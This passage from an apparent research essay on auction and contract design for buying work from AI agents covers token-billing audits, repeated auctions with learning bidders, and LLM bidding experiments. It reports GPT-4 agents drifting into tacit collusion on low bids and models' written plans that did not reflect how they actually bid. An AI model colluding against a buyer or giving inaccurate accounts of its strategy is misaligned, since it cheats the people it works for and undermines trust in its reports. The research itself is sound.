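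An operator without cash can also buy a guarantee from a surety, a company that pays the buyer if the operator does not. Calveras and colleagues study this remedy, which United States law requires on larger federal construction contracts. A surety that knew each agent's chance of success would charge A at least 0.1 × 50 = 5 dollars and B at least 0.4 × 60 = 24. B would then lose 10 dollars instead of gaining 14, and A would still make 10. If the surety couldn't tell the agents apart and charged both 10 dollars, B would still gain 4 by lying. A surety for AI agents would therefore need the same tests and past results as a buyer, but it could spread the cost of collecting them over many jobs.

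### Questioning or discarding low bids

Article 69 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's main law on public procurement, requires public buyers to ask for an explanation when a bid seems abnormally low, though it doesn't define "abnormally low". Acceptable explanations include an economical production method or an original technical solution. The buyer can reject the bid if the evidence doesn't account for the price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labour law.

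An AI agent's operator could justify a low bid with token records from similar jobs and the price it pays for its base model. This evidence would support the bid if the operator runs a cheaper model or reuses earlier work, but not if it guessed. Such records would confirm that B's cost is 10 dollars, but the buyer would need separate evidence of B's chance of success. Investigating each bid by hand would cost more than many small jobs are worth, but a buyer could automate the first step by flagging bids below what any agent has spent on tokens to pass a similar task.

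Some public bodies have rejected very low bids automatically. In an average-bid auction, the bidder closest to some average of all the bids wins, rather than the cheapest. In the version that Italian public bodies used for many construction contracts, firms offered discounts from a maximum price. Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 5, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 20 and 40%. The buyer sets aside the highest and lowest tenth (40% and 5%) and averages the rest, which gives 13.9%. It then averages the remaining discounts above 13.9%, which gives 16.25%. The highest discount below 16.25% wins, so the firm that offered 16% gets the contract at the price it bid, and the firms that offered 20% and 40% get nothing.

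This excludes reckless bidders, but also unusually efficient ones. Each firm does best by guessing what the others will offer, so its bid reveals little about its cost. If they all offer the same discount, the winner is chosen by chance. The rule also gives groups of bidders a reason to steer the average, which a later section covers.

Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, studied what happened when Italian public bodies replaced the average-bid rule with first-price auctions. The city and county of Turin switched in 2003 while others kept the old rule, so Decarolis could compare how outcomes changed in the two groups. First-price auctions led to lower winning prices, but also to larger cost overruns and longer delays.

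A buyer that pays an AI agent a fixed sum for work that passes a test is better protected from overruns than these public bodies were, but it can still lose time if a low bidder gives up. Requiring a deposit addresses this risk without rejecting the efficient bidder's offer, so there is little reason to use the average-bid rule where deposits are practical.

### Low bids followed by requests for more money

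Even a fixed price doesn't protect a buyer that can't afford to start again. Suppose an honest operator would do a job for its cost of 45 dollars. A rival whose cost is 50 dollars bids 30 and wins. Halfway through, it says the task is bigger than described and asks for 60 dollars in total. Starting again with the honest operator would cost the buyer 45 dollars plus a delay worth 15, so the buyer gains nothing by refusing. If the buyer pays, the less efficient operator makes a profit of 10 dollars.

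The signalling game of Cantarelli and colleagues shows why a buyer might accept low bids even when it expects this. A contractor is either able or unable to deliver at a low price, and only the contractor knows which. Both kinds gain from winning, and the buyer pays any overrun, so both bid low and the price reveals nothing. Suppose the work is worth 100 dollars, the low bid is 60 and an unable contractor overruns by 50. If γ is the share of able contractors, accepting a low bid earns the buyer

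100 − 60 − 50(1 − γ)

on average. The buyer accepts whenever γ is above 20%, although it loses 10 dollars each time the contractor turns out to be unable.

Cantarelli and colleagues propose making contractors accountable for overruns and benchmarking their estimates. A buyer of AI work can easily do both. If an operator's final prices average twice its bids, the buyer can double its next bid before comparing it with others. The buyer can also require the agent to save its files and notes in a form another agent can use. If the honest operator in the example could then finish the second half for $25 without delay, the rival could not demand more than the $30 it had bid.

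### Paying for metered use

When a task is too open-ended to price in advance, the buyer can use a cost-plus contract, which repays the operator's actual costs and adds a fee. The operator then doesn't lose money if the job costs more than forecast, so it has no reason to abandon an expensive job. But if the buyer still chooses the agent with the lowest cost estimate, an operator can underestimate to win the job and still have its full costs repaid. The buyer should compare fees and past costs instead.

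The contract also rewards padding. If the fee is 10% of costs, an operator earns 3 dollars by spending 30 and 6 dollars by spending 60. A fixed fee removes that reward but gives the operator no reason to economise. Even with a fixed fee, an operator that is also the provider gains from every extra token.

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, show that a buyer can do better with a menu of contracts. Suppose one operator's costs are 20 dollars and another's are 40, and the buyer doesn't know which is which. It offers a choice:

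- a fixed price of 25 dollars, or
- 8 dollars plus 80% of actual costs.

The efficient operator would make 5 dollars under the fixed price and 4 under cost-sharing, so it chooses the fixed price. The less efficient operator would lose 15 dollars under the fixed price and break even under cost-sharing, so it chooses cost-sharing. Their choices reveal their costs, and the buyer pays the efficient operator 25 dollars and the other 40, instead of offering both 40. The efficient operator keeps all of each dollar it saves, while the other keeps 20 cents. Repaying a larger share of costs would let the buyer lower the fixed price, but would give the less efficient operator even less reason to save.

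The menu works only if the buyer can see actual costs. Otherwise, the efficient operator could choose cost-sharing, submit a false bill for 40 dollars, and receive 40 dollars for work that cost it 20.

The same is true of Porter and colleagues' rule of repaying verified costs plus a share of the surplus. With a 5% share, an agent that wastes a dollar loses 5 cents, so it has a slight reason to be careful. If it bills a dollar it never spent and the buyer doesn't notice, it gains 95 cents. If its operator is also the provider and makes 40 cents on each dollar of tokens, the operator nets 35 cents for every dollar the agent actually wastes.

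Porter and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, in which each agent shares only in the difference between the actual surplus and the best expected surplus without that agent. In the auction among A, B and C, A would earn 1 dollar if it succeeded and lose 4 if it failed, for an average gain of 50 cents. The losing bidders would earn nothing on average, and the buyer would keep 59.50 of the 60-dollar surplus instead of 51. Verification matters even more in this version, because A can expect to gain only 50 cents from honest work.

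### How token bills grow

A token bill can be too high even when the work is good. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes token inflation, in which a service bills for unnecessary or invented tokens, from call inflation, in which it adds unnecessary or invented calls to models or tools. A provider can also run a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token gives providers an incentive to overreport, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. For example, a model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider might report four. In tests on one small model, a provider that had to disclose the model's token probabilities could still overcharge by up to 11.2% without reporting an implausible sequence. Under stricter sampling settings,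 the maximum fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

Overreporting tokens also lets a provider advertise a price below cost. If it charges 20% less per token and reports 25% more tokens, it earns the same revenue per answer as an honest rival, but its lower advertised price attracts more customers. An operator that chooses its base model by the advertised price would then underestimate its costs in good faith.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, when a bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, charging by character is the only way to remove the reward for misreporting. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages one token for every four characters could charge $2.50 per million characters instead. Its average margin would stay about the same, though it would earn more on some answers than on others. The buyer can count the characters itself, except in hidden reasoning. The provider still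 earns more from longer answers.

Audits of real services have found signs of both overbilling and substitution. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to several providers' models. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. Because this check relies on reported token counts, it can miss inflated use. One of the eight gateways that passed reported 82% more output tokens than the official service for the same questions. For GPT-5, a classifier attributed 97% of the official service's answers to the right model, but only 13% of one gateway's answers.

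In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model connections from three popular unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access or serve countries where the official service is unavailable. Eleven failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. An operator that tests its agent on the official service and then switches to such a reseller will greatly overstate its chance of success when it bids. If payment depends on the outcome, the operator bears the resulting loss, so it has good reason to check its supplier.

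### How well audits work

Checking the token count of visible text requires access to the model's token probabilities. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have an auditor estimate how many tokens the model would use on average for each answer. The auditor subtracts this from the reported count to get an excess E, and updates a running total M that starts at 1:

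new M = old M × (1 + λE).

The weight λ is small enough to keep M from going negative. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and M does not grow on average, so the chance that M ever passes 20 is at most 5%. If λ were 0.07, M would pass 20 after 45 answers with one extra token each, or after 23 answers with two extra tokens each.

Hidden reasoning is harder to check. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider commit to a coded record of its reasoning. An auditor then samples small parts of the record to check the length of the reasoning and its relevance to the answer. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits that rely on the provider's own evidence can't guarantee a correct bill, so buyers need evidence from a source the provider doesn't control.

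A provider can also report every token correctly but secretly make the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that sends each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction makes a normal service's answers much longer but has much less effect on answers that the provider has already lengthened.

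An auditor can require a cooperating provider to prove how it produced a random sample of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such spot checks to detect substituted models, reduced numerical precision and overreported tokens.

| Audit | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Artola Velasco and colleagues, token counts | Caught cheating within about 70 answers; flagged no honest provider in tests |
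| CoIn, hidden reasoning | Caught 94.7% of cheating, but 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens were false |
| Chen and colleagues, lengthened answers | Caught 85.1% with 40 requests, averaged over different rates of cheating; false alarms averaged below 2% |
| Guo and colleagues, random proofs | About 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching cheating on a tenth of requests; about 1% less throughput |

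The calculated figure of 3,000 checks assumes that an auditor recognises only 1% of dishonest answers and never accuses an honest provider. If the auditor recognised every dishonest answer, 29 checks would be enough.

False alarms can be more common in practice than in tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' audit flagged seven of 15 real services, six of them with scores exactly at the threshold. It flagged six of the eight services that advertised GPT-5.4 or its smaller version, and none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini. This may be because the newer models respond less to the added instruction. The researchers say the signals aren't conclusive evidence of manipulation.

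Substitution is hardest to detect when the replacement closely resembles the original. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests how likely a service's answers would be if they came from the claimed model. When a provider sent a tenth of requests to the model's previous release, the test caught it 33% to 69% of the time with 200 requests in most settings, and 62% to 93% of the time with 400. In one setting with long answers, the detection rate never rose above 7%.

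Providers can also save money with quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that benchmark scores barely distinguish quantised models from the originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three statistical tests, none of which reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. Even if the answers are almost as good, the buyer still pays for computing it didn't receive.

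The bill for a multi-step job can be wrong even when the token counts are correct. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who authorises two model calls. The agent's software could add a third, or an intermediary could bill one genuine receipt twice. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the user signs limits on calls and spending, and each party signs a record when it hands a call to the next. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal throughput, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. TokenProv requires the intermediary and the provider to take part. It also can't show whether an authorised call was necessary, so the buyer still needs a spending limit.

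An audit deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose 10 dollars of every 100-dollar bill is for false tokens, and an auditor checks one bill in twenty with CoIn's 40.1% detection rate. The auditor catches about 2% of the padded bills, so the penalty has to be about 500 dollars per caught bill. A large provider could pay that and would also risk losing customers. An unofficial reseller might disappear, as four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had done by the time their paper was published. An operator that uses a reseller should pay in arrears or ask the reseller for a deposit.

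## Choosing an auction rule for agents that learn from past auctions

Under a truthful rule, an agent does best by bidding honestly, but it still has to discover this. Many bidding programs don't use auction theory. They try different bids, record what each one earned, and repeat those that did well. Such a program ends up bidding honestly only if honest bids have earned it more than other bids. An agent that loses every auction earns nothing from any of its bids, so it can't learn from its earnings that honest bids are better.

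Most research on this problem concerns advertising auctions, in which the bidders are buying, but the results carry over to reverse auctions, in which the bidders are selling. Suppose the buyer will pay at most 100 dollars for a job. A seller whose cost is 30 dollars is then like an advertiser that values a slot at 70 dollars, and asking for 60 dollars is like bidding 40. An advertiser that bids less than its value therefore corresponds to a seller that asks for more than its cost.

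### Two ways to learn from results

An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned over a series of auctions and what it would have earned by using the best single ask every time. A no-regret algorithm makes the average gap per auction shrink towards zero. One common version, multiplicative weights, starts by giving every possible ask the same weight and picks asks at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction, it works out what every ask would have earned against the rivals' actual asks, and updates all the weights:

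new weight = old weight × (1 + η × profit).

The learning rate η is a small number that sets how fast the agent reacts. Suppose η is 0.01 and a seller with a cost of 50 dollars chooses among asks of 50, 70 and 90 in a second-price auction. If its only rival asks for 60, an ask of 50 would have won and earned 10 dollars, so its weight rises by 10%. The other two would have lost, so their weights stay the same. If the rival asks for 40, all three would have lost and no weight changes.

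Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each ask. The agent usually picks the ask with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the estimate for the ask it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × highest estimate).

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how heavily the agent weights future profit. In this basic form, the agent learns nothing from an auction about the asks it didn't use.

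### Why the losing bidder may never learn

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each enter a value into a multiplicative-weights agent. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions while the users' values stay fixed.

In a reverse auction, the equivalent would be two sellers with fixed costs of 30 and 50 dollars and a price ceiling of 100. Both start with random asks. The cheaper seller soon learns that any ask below 50 wins, because its rival never asks for less than its cost of 50. These asks all earn the same amount, since the rival's ask sets the price. Once the cheaper seller always asks for less than 50, the other seller loses no matter what it asks, and its weights stop changing.

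If the cheaper seller asked for 60 dollars ten times before settling below 50, its rival's weight on an honest ask of 50 would grow to 2.6 times each of its weights on 70 and 90. The rival would then keep asking for 50 only about 56% of the time, however many more auctions it entered.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the losing agent keeps using every possible bid up to its value with some probability. In their simulation of five million auctions, with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27. Honest bids would have produced a price of 0.5, and bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 would have averaged 0.25, so the loser had learned very little. If a losing seller's asks stay spread evenly from 50 to 100 dollars, the buyer pays 75 dollars on average instead of 50.

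The right seller still gets the work, so the winner gains what the buyer loses. The outcome-contingent rule has the same weakness, because the runner-up's score sets how much the buyer keeps. More bidders should reduce the loss, although Kolumbus and Nisan say it is far from clear that it would then be small.

An operator can exploit the loser's failure to learn by lying to its own agent. In one example, an operator with a value of 0.4 faces a rival with a value of 0.5. The agent always loses if the operator tells it the truth, but if the operator enters a value of 1, the agent always wins and pays about 0.27, for an average gain of 0.13.

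In the equivalent case for sellers, a seller whose cost is 60 dollars tells its agent that the cost is zero and wins every job from a rival whose cost is 50. The seller receives about 73 dollars a job, whereas the buyer would have paid 60 under honest bidding, and each job costs 10 dollars more to do than if the rival had done it. An auditor who inspected the agent's bidding software would find nothing wrong, because the false cost is an input from the operator.

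A losing agent is also cheap to bribe. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the owner of the strongest bidder in a second-price auction can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. Their own bids earn nothing, so even a tiny payment is enough to change what they learn to bid. In a reverse auction, the losers would learn to ask for the full 100 dollars, and the buyer would pay the winner that amount.

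*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from second-price auctions to nearly all truthful auctions that don't use randomness. It also finds that in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction, the loser does learn to bid honestly if its learning rate is sufficiently faster than the winner's, because it then learns enough from the few early rounds in which honest bidding was profitable. A buyer can't rely on this, because operators choose the learning rates and the faster learner may be the winner.

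### When the best agent changes from task to task

The loser in these examples fails to learn because the same agent always wins. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders whose values change at random every round. These bidders use mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely choose a bid that has clearly earned less than another. After an initial period of random bidding, they bid honestly in second-price auctions with high probability.

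Suppose the seller with a cost of 50 dollars faces a rival whose cost is 30 on some tasks and 65 on others. Whenever the rival asks for 65, an ask of 50 earns 15 dollars and an ask of 70 earns nothing. As these tasks recur, the seller gets more evidence that asking for its true cost pays more. The proof requires that every possible level of competition occur often enough, and each agent has to learn a bid for each value it might have. In simulations, the agents learned much faster than the proof guarantees.

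Feng and colleagues find similarly good results for first-price auctions with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both bidders learn to bid half their value, as standard theory predicts.

How often the ranking of agents changes from task to task therefore matters to a buyer of AI work. If one agent is cheaper on database work and another on interface design, both win sometimes and both can learn. If one agent is best at nearly everything, the others learn little and the winner gets a high price, which is another reason for the buyer to assign such work centrally. The share of past auctions each agent won gives the buyer a rough idea of which case applies.

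### Making every ask matter

When the ranking is stable, the buyer can create the missing evidence in favor of honest bidding. Aggarwal and colleagues add a small amount of randomness to a truthful auction, so that an honest bid always earns strictly more on average than any other bid.

A buyer could do this, for instance, by picking one seller at random in 5% of its auctions and drawing a price at random between 0 and 100 dollars. The seller gets the job at that price if it asked for that much or less, and otherwise nobody does the job. A seller with a cost of 50 dollars that asks for 70 misses every price between 50 and 70. Those prices come up a fifth of the time and would have given it an average profit of 10 dollars, so the high ask loses it an average of 2 dollars each time the buyer picks it. Asking for 30 loses it the same amount, because it would have to do the job at prices between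 30 and 50, which are below its cost.

Suppose the job is worth 100 dollars to the buyer and the sellers' costs are 30 and 50 dollars. The buyer keeps 50 dollars from a second-price auction if both sellers ask their true costs, but only 18.50 on average from a random-price round. If 5% of rounds use random prices, the buyer keeps about 48 dollars a job once the sellers have learned to ask their true costs. Without random-price rounds, it would keep only 25 dollars if the losing seller's asks stayed spread evenly above its cost.

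Aggarwal and colleagues prove that any truthful auction can be adjusted in this way so that mean-based agents learn to bid honestly, whatever their learning rates. The adjustment also removes almost all of what an operator could gain by giving its own agent a false figure, because each agent ends up bidding the figure its operator entered, and a false one no longer changes what the rival learns.

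More randomness teaches the agents faster but increases the buyer's loss in every round. Under a single fixed rule, with a standard learning rate, the buyer's total loss over T auctions grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). The buyer can reduce this to roughly √T by using a strongly randomised auction until the agents have learned, then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. Ignoring constants, this cuts the loss over 10,000 auctions from 1,000 units to 100. No schedule can reduce the loss below order √T.

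Honest bidding can continue after the switch because the loser's weights already favour its honest ask, and further losses don't change them. The buyer has to fix the date of the switch in advance, because if it depended on the bids, agents could gain by influencing it.

The analysis of the buyer's loss assumes that there are two agents, that their values are fixed, and that after every round they learn what each possible bid would have earned. It also assumes that agents never bid more than their value, which for sellers means never asking for less than their cost. As the last section showed, operators of AI agents sometimes have reasons to ask for less than cost. New agents and base models would also arrive after the teaching phase ended, so a marketplace with many newcomers would probably do better to keep a small share of random rounds permanently.

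### First price and the effect of feedback

The winner of a first-price auction is paid what it asked, so it has a reason to keep testing higher asks. Whenever the 30-dollar seller asks for more than 50 dollars, its 50-dollar rival can see that a slightly lower ask, still above 50, would have won at a profit. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids of two mean-based agents with fixed values settle into a stable pattern, the higher-value bidder almost always wins and pays close to the second-highest value. In the reverse auction, the buyer would pay about 50 dollars. Operators also have no lasting reason to misinform their agents.

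*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) reports experiments in which bids from multiplicative weights and another common algorithm sometimes failed to settle on an equilibrium. The good result for a single item also may not extend to auctions for several items at once. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one worth half as much as the other. When users chose strategically what to tell their agents, they kept 89% of the total value and left the auctioneer 11%, compared with the auctioneer's 33% in the standard equilibrium. A buyer that awards a large job and a small one in the same auction could face a similar problem.

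Q-learning agents produced the opposite ranking of the two formats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two agents bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran the experiment 1,000 times for each format, with up to a million auctions per run. Average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction. For two sellers with no costs and a 100-dollar ceiling, the equivalent prices are 5 dollars in the second-price auction and 76 dollars in the first-price auction.

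The agents had no memory of their rival's past bids, so they could not follow a plan to punish undercutting. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low bids to the way the agents update their estimates. With their γ of 0.99, an agent that bids 0.3 and wins half the time comes to value that bid at about 35, compared with about 30 for winning half the time at 0.4. If both are bidding 0.3 and one tries 0.4, it wins every time, so the other starts experimenting and may also move to 0.4. Both now earn less than they did at 0.3, and their estimates for 0.3 are still too high, so they gradually lower their bids again.

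A second-price auction lacks this downward pull because the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays. The researchers tested this explanation against several others. When they started the agents at bids of 0.4, bids climbed back to the competitive level in the second-price auction but stayed low in the first-price auction. Limiting the agents' experiments to neighbouring bids made little difference. When the researchers added an artificial push towards low bids, bids fell below the competitive level in the second-price auction too.

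First-price bids rose close to the competitive level when the auctioneer announced the winning bid. This feedback lets a Q-learning agent work out what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. For example, if its rival wins with a bid of 0.4, the agent learns that a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second price to first price.

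A buyer that runs first-price auctions for simple learning agents therefore has good reason to publish the winning ask. Publishing it is riskier when agents can remember and respond to one another's bids. In the theory of repeated games, better information about rivals makes tacit collusion more stable, because bidders can detect undercutting and punish it.

Later work casts doubt on how common the low bids are. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced them, but the low bids disappeared when the Q-learning agents used different settings or bid against other popular algorithms. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion among such agents is the exception. Their alternative explanation for low revenue in first-price advertising auctions is that many advertisers maximise their return per dollar spent instead of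 their profit. This probably matters less for AI agents selling work, since an agent's cost of doing a job doesn't depend on the price it asks.

Both agents in the Q-learning experiments also had the same value, so neither was bound to lose. The experiments therefore did not test the second-price auction in the situation where Kolumbus and Nisan found that it fails, and the 0.95 figure is not evidence that second price will work for a buyer with one dominant agent.

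### Language models as bidders

A language model can read the rules, so it might work out that honesty is best before its first auction. It might also apply advice meant for a different kind of auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models bid in standard laboratory auctions with three bidders. The table gives the average gap between a model's bid and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

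| Model | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid almost perfectly under both rules. When GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama made errors under the second-price rule, they mostly bid below value, which in a reverse auction would mean asking for more than the job costs.

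GPT-5-mini did much worse when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder saw only a rough signal of it. Its error was then 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price auctions. AI agents bidding for tasks face the same winner's curse when a task's hidden difficulty affects all of them.

The older models seem to have had a habit of bidding below their value whatever the payment rule. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked models to write a short plan before each bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price and 60% of third-price. Its average bid was between 82% and 88% of its value under each rule. Bidding below value makes sense only in the first-price auction. Changing the payment rule will do little to make such a model bid honestly.

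### Making honesty easier to recognise

A truthful rule may be hard to recognise as truthful. Suppose a seller with a cost of $50 considers asking for $60 in a sealed second-price auction. At best, asking for $60 earns it a profit of $50, if its rival asks for $100. At worst, asking for $50 loses the auction and earns it nothing. To see that $50 is the better ask, the seller has to compare the two results for every ask its rival could make.

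In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which Zhu and colleagues test on language models. A rule meets it if, whenever a bidder could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. A clock auction meets this standard. In the reverse version, the price starts at 100 dollars and falls in small steps, and each seller decides at each step whether to stay. The last seller left gets the job at the price where its final rival dropped out. When the price is 60, a seller with a cost of 50 can stay without risk because it can still leave before the price falls below its cost, whereas leaving now would earn it nothing.

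Zhu and colleagues assigned three bidders values between $0 and $49 and compared sealed bids with an ascending clock auction, the type of clock auction used when bidders are buying.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

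The clock did not reveal when rivals dropped out, so the improvement came from simpler decisions rather than new information. But a clock auction requires many more model calls. If the price falls from $100 to $50 in 50-cent steps, each seller who stays in makes about 100 decisions. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids.

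Describing a sealed auction more clearly takes almost no effort and can help some models bid more accurately. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically leave an imaginary clock auction. This helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini, which already bid close to its value. When Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. The evidence for these two improvements is weaker after accounting for all 20 prompts the researchers tried.

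Prompting agents to reason more did not reliably help. A prompt to consider the worst case made no clear difference overall, and a prompt to think about the other bidders raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A buyer can put the useful explanation in its task announcement, but the operator writes the agent's prompt and can use it to counteract that explanation.

The models' written plans did not reliably show whether an explanation had worked. Bids improved after the explanation about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. A buyer should therefore compare bids with known costs instead of relying on an agent's account of its strategy.

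Zhu and colleagues report that the stronger models they tested already bid close to their values, so more capable models may need less help. But two models can behave very differently under the same rule. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. The right bidder won all 60 auctions, so a buyer that checked only who won would have missed the difference. Operators can change models at any time, so the buyer should repeat such tests when an agent's bidding changes.

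### One phrase in the prompt

Most of these tests used single auctions, but an agent that keeps notes can adapt over a series of them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 agents did so. Two agents with the same value v for the item bid in 300 first-price auctions. Each saw the results of the last 100 auctions, including the lowest bid that would have won, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies.

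Changing one phrase in the agents' prompt changed their profits. Some agents read that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when they win, while others read that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true. The average profit per agent was 0.115v with the first phrase and 0.006v with the second, where v is the item's value. Since the two agents' profits and the price add up to v, the auctioneer received about 77% of v with the first phrase and 99% with the second.

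These agents received the same kind of feedback that had restored competition among Q-learning agents, but the first group still bid low. A buyer therefore can't assume that publishing the winning ask will make language-model agents compete. The experiment dates from March 2024 and covers only 24 runs. Fish and colleagues later repeated one of their price-setting experiments with GPT-5.2, but not the auctions.

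Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful learning when they ran repeated sealed-bid auctions and showed the bidders earlier results. This may be partly because, unlike Fish and colleagues' agents, their bidders did not keep running notes. In a simpler task, a single GPT-4 agent found the most profitable price in 12 of 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them. An operator's choice of memory system may therefore affect how an agent bids as much as the choice of model does.

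### Reporting a chance of success as well as a cost

In all these laboratory auctions, the bidder reports one number. In the private-value tests, the model is told exactly what the item is worth to it, so the tests show whether it will report that number. An AI agent bidding for work has to estimate both p and c. MarketBench's live market collected a price and a chance of success, but its main result was the number of tasks solved, which doesn't show whether a wrong bid was a strategic misreport or a bad estimate.

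A buyer could test whether poor self-knowledge explains an agent's wrong reports by running practice auctions with artificial jobs. The buyer would tell each agent, for example, that it has a 60% chance of success and a cost of 10 dollars, decide success by a random draw, and pay under the rule it plans to use. On a 100-dollar job, the expected surplus is 50 dollars (60% of 100, minus 10), so if the agent reports a different figure, poor self-knowledge can't be the reason. The buyer could then repeat the practice auctions with the agent's memory switched on to see whether its reports become more or less honest as it gains experience.

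The table restates the main results for sellers in a reverse auction.

| Rule | Kind of learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second price, same seller always cheapest | No-regret, similar learning rates | Loser keeps asking for more than its cost, so the buyer overpays (Kolumbus and Nisan) |
| Second price, same seller always cheapest | No-regret, loser learns much faster | Loser learns to ask for its cost (Aggarwal and colleagues) |
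| Second price, costs vary by task | Mean-based, after random exploration | Honest asks (Feng and colleagues) |
| Second price with some randomness | Mean-based | Honest asks, at a small cost to the buyer (Aggarwal and colleagues) |
| First price, same seller always cheapest | Mean-based | Price close to the second-lowest cost, if asks settle (Kolumbus and Nisan) |
| Second price, equal costs | Q-learning | Competitive asks (Banchio and Skrzypacz) |
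| First price, winning ask hidden | Q-learning | High asks in some settings (Banchio and Skrzypacz), but not in others (Bichler and colleagues) |
| First price, winning ask published | Q-learning that updates every ask | Close to competitive asks (Banchio and Skrzypacz) |
| First price, lowest losing or winning ask shown | GPT-4 with notes | High or competitive asks, depending on one phrase in the prompt (Fish and colleagues) |
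| Second price, sealed | Language models in single auctions | Older models mostly ask for too much; GPT-5-mini is almost exactly honest (Shah and colleagues) |
| Clock auction | Older language models in single auctions | Asks closer to cost than with sealed bids (Zhu and colleagues) |

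## Stopping one operator from profiting by entering several bidders

A truthful rule's guarantee applies to a bidder acting alone. It doesn't cover two bidders that pool their profits, and on an open network one operator can enter any number of agents. In the earlier auction for a 100-dollar task, A's surplus is 60 dollars, B's is 50 and C's is 20. The winner in effect pays the buyer the runner-up's reported surplus, H. If each agent has its own operator, A expects a profit of 10 dollars and the buyer keeps 50.

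Now suppose one operator owns both A and B. If the operator doesn't enter B, C becomes the runner-up and H falls to 20. A's expected profit rises to 40 dollars and the buyer keeps only 20. The right agent still does the work, so the operator's extra 30 dollars come entirely from the buyer. A's report is still honest, so checking it against results wouldn't reveal that the operator had held B back.

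| Agents with the same owner | H | A's expected profit | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
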